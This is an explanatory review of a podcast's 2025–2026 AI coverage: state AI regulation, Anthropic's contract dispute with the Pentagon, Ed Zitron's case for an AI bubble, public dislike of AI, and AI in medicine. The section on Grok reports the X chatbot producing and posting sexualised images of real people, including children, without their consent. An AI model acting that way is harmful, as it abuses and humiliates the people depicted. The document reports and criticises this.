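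The states kept their power for the time being. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy*, saw room for more ambitious state laws, and Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, expected the coming months of tension between the states and Washington to matter a great deal. California passed a safety law for the most advanced AI models that September. According to Bauschard (2026), in *Innovation and Emerging Technologies*, House Republicans failed to revive the ban in the annual defense bill, so in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws and the Commerce Department to attach conditions to broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may make a legislature hesitate.

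### "Anthropic vs. the Pentagon," February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* O'Leary's episode came out that Friday, February 27. Her guest was Sheera Frenkel, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*.

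Anthropic already supplied AI to the military but barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use."

The two positions may sound similar, since the Pentagon wasn't asking for permission to break the law. Hard Fork's *At the Pentagon, OpenAI is In and Anthropic Is Out* (2026) identifies the center of the dispute as whether the difference in wording had any substance. It could matter quite a lot, because American agencies can buy commercial data about people's movements and habits, and AI makes it much easier to combine that data into a file on each person. A lawyer might approve such a program even though most people would call it mass surveillance. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human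 judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. The department can rewrite that policy, but a ban in a contract would still apply.

CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* describes two threats Hegseth could use if Anthropic refused. He could designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Or the government could try to make Anthropic provide what the military wanted by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first.

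O'Leary asked Frenkel whether these threats contradicted each other. The first implies that Anthropic's product is too dangerous for the government's suppliers to use, while the second implies that the military can't do without it.

The two threats can be reconciled. An official could think Claude was extremely useful but Anthropic was an unreliable supplier, and then either force the company to cooperate or replace it before the military became more dependent on it. As bargaining threats, both are ways to hurt a company that says no. But each needs a justification, and the justifications don't fit together well, because it would be strange to compel Anthropic to supply more of Claude if Claude were a security risk.

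The Pentagon still had a serious case. According to StationLM's machine-generated summary of a later interview with Frenkel, officials held that a private company shouldn't make these decisions, and that someone in the Pentagon should decide when AI is ready to control a weapon. Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026), an interview with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, adds that the department sees AI companies much as it sees traditional weapons suppliers. A missile manufacturer, for example, doesn't choose the targets. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

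This argument is strongest on surveillance, where Congress and the courts decide what the government may do to its citizens. It is weaker on autonomous weapons, because whether a model is reliable enough to fire without supervision is partly an engineering question, and the company that built the model knows a lot about how it fails. People would also expect a missile manufacturer to speak up if its missiles tended to hit the wrong target.

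Even if the Pentagon was right about who should decide, it could have ended the contract and bought AI from someone else. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of advanced AI, objected to the punishment for this reason. The label bars Anthropic from federal contracts and isolates it from other companies that do business with the government. He warned that it "could effectively murder Anthropic" if it remained in place. The company has survived, but he was right that it stood to lose much more than one customer.

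Anthropic didn't give way. By the day after O'Leary's episode, the government had determined that the company was a supply chain risk, as Hendrix (2026) noted in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Hard Fork described this as the harshest action the US government had taken against a major American company this century. Anthropic filed lawsuits in response, according to CSIS, which titled its next episode on the dispute "Anthropic Goes to Court While Claude Goes to War in Iran." The military was still using Claude despite the supposed risk, which strongly supports O'Leary's question.

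OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, with stated safeguards similar to the ones Anthropic had asked for. Horowitz attributes the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic more to clashing personalities and a loss of trust than to any disagreement over how the military was currently using AI. That would explain why the Pentagon could accept terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused Anthropic. Anthropic employees seem to have had a different explanation. According to StationLM's summary, they warned that a protection written into software "can be unwritten" the next day. If OpenAI's safeguards depend more on its software than on its contract, the two companies' terms differ more than they appear to.

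Anthropic kept its rules when the Pentagon, a very large customer, told it to drop them, so self-regulation worked better here than it had at OpenAI. But Anthropic lost its federal business as a result, and the Pentagon found another supplier within days.

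## Investment, public dislike and harm from AI products

Anthropic lost a large customer because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Five months earlier, a guest on the show had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money on their customers and had no way to stop.

Ed Zitron was the guest on *Is the A.I. Bubble Bursting?*, a September 2025 episode of What Next: TBD. He works in public relations, writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. In the machine transcript, O'Leary calls him "not a fan" of generative AI and says this is "exactly why we asked him on the show." She wanted to talk to him then because some investors and journalists had started to use the word "bubble." Sam Altman had used it too, though she thought it was debatable how seriously he meant it.

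### Ed Zitron's case for a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay far more for companies than their profits will ever justify, and prices collapse when enough people notice. Zitron's argument starts with the cost of running a chatbot, which uses expensive chips called GPUs for every reply, whereas most software costs very little to supply to each extra user. A heavy user on a flat monthly fee can easily cost the company more than they pay. Zitron said some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cost the company hundreds or even thousands of dollars a month on subscriptions that topped out at $200.

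He said OpenAI expected about $12.7 billion in revenue in 2025 and had leaked that it would lose $8 billion, after losing $5 billion the year before. He thought it would lose $12 billion to $15 billion. Anthropic had leaked a loss of $3 billion, and he guessed $5 billion to $10 billion. His higher figures rest largely on distrust of the companies. Listeners also heard that they couldn't check the figures because OpenAI was private and didn't have to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

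Zitron was also suspicious of "annualized revenue," which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company can report a large annualized figure even if many of that month's customers soon leave. OpenAI claimed five million paying business subscribers, but 500,000 of them belonged to California State University, which paid $15 million for a year, or $2.50 per person per month. Zitron put the normal price at $35. OpenAI was also offering some customers a month of its team plan for a dollar. He thought it would need at least $50 a month from every user to make a profit. His examples are a good reason not to judge the business by its subscriber count. They don't show that OpenAI misstated its revenue, and Zitron said he didn't think it was falsifying its accounts.

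O'Leary raised what she called "the Uber hypothesis," the idea that investors can cover a company's losses until it works out how to make money. "I know you think that's bull," she said. "Tell me why." Zitron replied that Uber had burned $25 billion to $30 billion in more than a decade. By his estimate, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had spent about $250 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had raised roughly another $100 billion. He concluded that in three years the AI companies had burned about ten times as much as Uber.

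That comparison is too harsh. A startup hasn't necessarily spent all the money it has raised, some of its spending is rent for those same data centers, and the owner of a data center can use it for other customers. Zitron makes a better point about running costs. Uber's drivers buy their own gas, while an AI company pays for the computing behind every answer. He said it was as if each Uber car used $50,000 of fuel a month.

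He also said AI was supporting the economy. He expected big technology companies to spend $400 billion on building in 2025, and he said this spending had added more to American growth in the first half of the year than consumer spending. But when O'Leary asked whether the Trump administration might treat AI companies as too big to fail, he said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "nothing would change." He estimated the whole AI industry's revenue at $35 billion to $40 billion, about the same as revenue from smartwatches.

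Both statements could be true if the economy depends on the construction rather than the chatbots. But then a collapse would hurt even builders and chipmakers with no interest in ChatGPT. Introducing a debate between Bateman and Zitron (2025) that November, the Carnegie Endowment warned that a bad bet on AI could crash the stock market and cause a recession. Zitron told O'Leary that "real people are going to lose money."

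### Whether AI is useful

A useful product can lose money, and Zitron's argument that generative AI isn't much use was weaker. O'Leary cited an MIT report in which 95 percent of businesses were getting no return from it, a finding she called "phenomenally striking." Much of the money had gone into things like sales emails, which she compared to making Microsoft Outlook "a little snazzier."

Zitron said the report showed that everybody was trying AI and it wasn't working. He said the models couldn't learn on the job because they aren't conscious. But a program doesn't need consciousness to learn. The practical problem is that a chatbot may not carry a correction from one task to the next, which developers can work on.

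O'Leary's own experience made her more hesitant. She mentioned a sibling who programs with AI but checks the code, and an oncologist who had made an "incredible model" of her tumor before surgery. "That's where I have some pause," she said. Zitron answered that such scientific tools use machine learning but aren't large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that Altman likes to blur the two. The distinction is fair, because a program that maps a tumor from a scan may have little in common with ChatGPT, and its success doesn't show that ChatGPT will pay for itself.

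His remarks on programming are now outdated. He told O'Leary that he had not found anyone who had replaced a programmer with AI, and that the uses of generative AI had hardly changed in six to twelve months. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so O'Leary's sibling was a good guide to how programmers would work.

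In an April 2026 episode, the show tried "vibe coding," which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Slate's chief technology officer was one of the guests. Slate's description of the episode put the word "abilities" in quotation marks.

### Revenue, spending and the falls of autumn 2026

The show re-aired the Zitron interview in late December 2025, in a series that checked back with the year's guests. The description of Slate's *Is the A.I. Bubble Bursting?* (2025) mentions no change in Zitron's views. It includes the joke that AI can do everything "except feasibly turn a profit," which credits the technology with far more than Zitron did.

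By then, OpenAI had avoided one danger he had described. He had said that the company would die if it couldn't become a for-profit, and that its investor SoftBank would probably halve a $40 billion funding round if the conversion didn't happen by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. O'Leary's narration had placed the change in May, when the company had only announced the plan.

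Revenue was growing too. In January 2026 the technology talk show TBPN (2026) quoted Altman saying that OpenAI had added more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in a month, just from selling other businesses access to its models. Zitron's warning about annualized figures applies here, since the increase amounts to roughly $83 million in extra revenue each month, before costs. That was still fast growth for one part of a company that had expected $12.7 billion in total revenue for 2025.

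Spending was also growing. On the podcast Pablo Torre Finds Out, the journalist Derek Thompson put it at $700 billion a year. He said AI companies would have to make hundreds of billions of dollars a year within 24 months for this not to be a bubble. Thompson's test is more useful than Zitron's claim that profit is impossible, because it has a number and a deadline. If OpenAI repeated Altman's good month every month for two years, that part of its business would add about $24 billion a year, and other products and companies would have to supply the rest.

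The show returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence, Very Real Debt*, an episode featuring Ed Elson, co-host of the podcast *Prof G Markets*. AI investment had pushed the S&P 500 to record highs and made the market more volatile. Slate asked in the episode description whether this was growing pains "or the wobble before the fall."

AI stocks fell that autumn, after the latest episodes found in a search. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

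Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, the same concerns Zitron had been raising. They also worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, which is a different fear, because an investor who thought data centers were worthless wouldn't mind a delay.

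In her narration, O'Leary had compared the boom to the dot-com bubble, when Pets.com was a household name. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after that bubble burst. In early December 2026, even after the latest falls, the index was still higher than at any time in the month when Zitron's interview first aired. Zitron has been right so far that investors would come to doubt the profits, but he was wrong about how soon the business would collapse.

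### "The A.I. Disruption Is Here"

On February 20, 2026, the show released an episode whose title seems to contradict Zitron's. The guest was Emily Peck of *Slate Money* and Axios, who had hosted the show's first episode on ChatGPT. Slate said in its description that AI companies were pushing the stock market ever higher while workers wondered what their role would be, and that the market outside the big AI companies seemed "to be wondering the same thing."

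The episodes' claims about money are compatible, because a technology can ruin established businesses without making its inventors rich, especially if several companies sell nearly the same product and keep cutting the price. The episodes conflict on whether AI was changing much, since Zitron had insisted that adoption was high and disruption low. Investors' fears don't resolve that disagreement, because people can sell shares for fear of a disruption that never happens.

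If AI works well enough to replace other companies' products, those companies' shares should fall. If AI doesn't work, or works but isn't profitable, shares in AI companies and their suppliers should fall first. The steep fall in chip stocks in autumn 2026 looks more like the second case.

Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer and activist, came on the show that summer to discuss his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Slate's description presented two possible harms, with AI either "stealing your job or simply tanking the stock market." According to the introduction to another interview with him, also titled *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), Doctorow is less interested in what AI can do than in the investment bubble and the new ways of organizing work that companies are building on it. A "reverse centaur" is his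 term for a person who serves a machine instead of being helped by one. An employer can put workers in this position with software that isn't very good, so long as the employer believes in it. Some of the disruption could therefore be real even if Zitron was right about the products.

### Why people dislike AI

The guest on "Does Anyone Like A.I.?", released on May 10, 2026, was Nilay Patel, editor in chief of the technology site The Verge. In the episode description, Slate wrote that it was widely known that "artificial intelligence sucks" and that everyone would probably hate AI less "if we could just see some upside to it." The description does not indicate how O'Leary responded to Patel.

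Patel had set out his own explanation less than three weeks earlier in *THE PEOPLE DO NOT YEARN FOR AUTOMATION* (Patel, 2026). He blamed what he calls "software brain," a way of seeing the world that "fits everything into algorithms and databases and loops." One of his examples is the law. To someone with software brain, a legal code may look like a program that a computer could run, but judges often have to decide what is reasonable in a situation nobody foresaw. Patel thinks the industry is wrong to treat its unpopularity as a marketing problem. People have already tried AI, and he thinks that experience is why they dislike it.

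Zitron had a simpler explanation. He told O'Leary that many people wrote to him because they felt "gaslit" by praise for products that didn't work for them. If he is right, better products should make AI more popular, but if Patel is right, they could make it less popular because companies would use them to automate more of people's lives.

AI's critics also have to explain why so many people use it. In *The people do not yearn for automation*, Willison (2026) praised Patel's essay and pointed out that ChatGPT's usage was soaring even though the public disliked AI. People can dislike AI and still use it. Some use it because their employer expects it, and others like the chatbot they chose but resent the one that appeared in their email.

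Slate has often described AI as something companies impose on people. For an episode on 2025's most dystopian technology, Slate complained that AI's boosters had spent the year "wedging the tech into our lives." In February 2026, Mia Sato of The Verge discussed AI in shops. Slate said that customers and staff alike might not see the point of it.

An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, supports part of this picture. It found that most American adults wanted AI to slow down, although 21 percent had used it, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The poll doesn't show that most people hate AI, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day can reasonably think the technology is moving too fast.

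People who never use a chatbot may still object to data centers if their electricity bills go up, and neither Patel's theory nor Zitron's is needed to explain that objection. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland came on the show in February 2026 to discuss his plan to deal with the energy costs that data centers create for consumers. That summer, a short episode for subscribers covered New York Governor Kathy Hochul's moratorium on new data centers.

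### Grok and sexual deepfakes

In January 2026 the show covered the harm that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was doing to people who hadn't chosen to use it. Around December 30, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Science Friday reported that Grok produced pictures of real people, including children, in transparent bikinis without their consent.

According to the description of Slate's episode *How Grok Filled X With Deepfake Porn*, users were using Grok to make deepfake porn "at an astonishing rate" and X's leadership was "egging them on." The guest was Jason Koebler, a founder of the technology news site 404 Media. Elon Musk, who owns X, had responded to some of the resulting bikini pictures with laughing emojis, which gives the accusation against X's leadership some support.

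Software for making fake nudes existed before Grok, but people had to find a special app and then somewhere to post the result. Grok both made the images and posted them on a network that politicians and celebrities use. A speaker on PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* compared this to connecting the notorious message board 4chan to a popular social network. The speaker said people used Grok to intimidate and harass others "at scale" and turned sexual abuse into a meme.

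X first limited some of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* called this a partial restriction. It did little for victims, since subscribers can harass people as easily as anyone else. In mid-January, X's safety team announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. If X could add these in two weeks, it could probably have added them before releasing the feature.

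Governments took longer to act. The reading list for The Verge's *Why nobody's stopping Grok* includes reports that the European Union was considering a ban on "nudification" apps and that the US Senate had passed a bill to let victims of such deepfakes sue, though a Senate vote alone doesn't make a bill law. The EU passed its ban, which took effect eleven months after the flood of images on X. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* gives the date as December 2, 2026, and says the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

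The case strongly supports Meredith Whittaker's argument that AI's present harms deserve urgent attention. The victims were easy to identify, and so was the company responsible, because Grok's owner also controlled the network where the pictures appeared.

AI pictures can also mislead people about the news. Fake images of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in custody circulated after American forces captured him in January 2026, according to Science Friday. Ali Breland of *The Atlantic* was the guest on the *What Next: TBD* episode "Iran's Memes Are Winning," from April 19, 2026. Slate described how Iran was using AI videos and mockery against the Trump administration, which was used to winning that sort of contest online. Labeling a video as AI-generated won't do much against mockery, though it can help people who might mistake the video for news.

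No episode from February to May 2026 was about election deepfakes or suicides linked to chatbots. The show did cover the dangers of other technology to children in those months, with two episodes on the gaming platform Roblox and one on a trial over social media addiction.

### "ChatGPT, MD"

In January 2026, the show devoted an episode to medicine, the field that had made O'Leary hesitate about Zitron's argument. The guest was Brittany Trang, who reports on health technology for Stat News. Slate asked in the episode description whether large language models were "ready to consult."

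Even Zitron had conceded to O'Leary on What Next: TBD that paperwork is a huge burden on doctors and that "it's good to reduce that," though he didn't think this could justify $400 billion of spending. An AI scribe listens to the appointment and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Because the doctor was in the room, they have a fair chance of noticing if the software records the wrong dose. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home may have no way to tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, so a model that is safe enough to take a doctor's notes may not be safe enough to replace the appointment.
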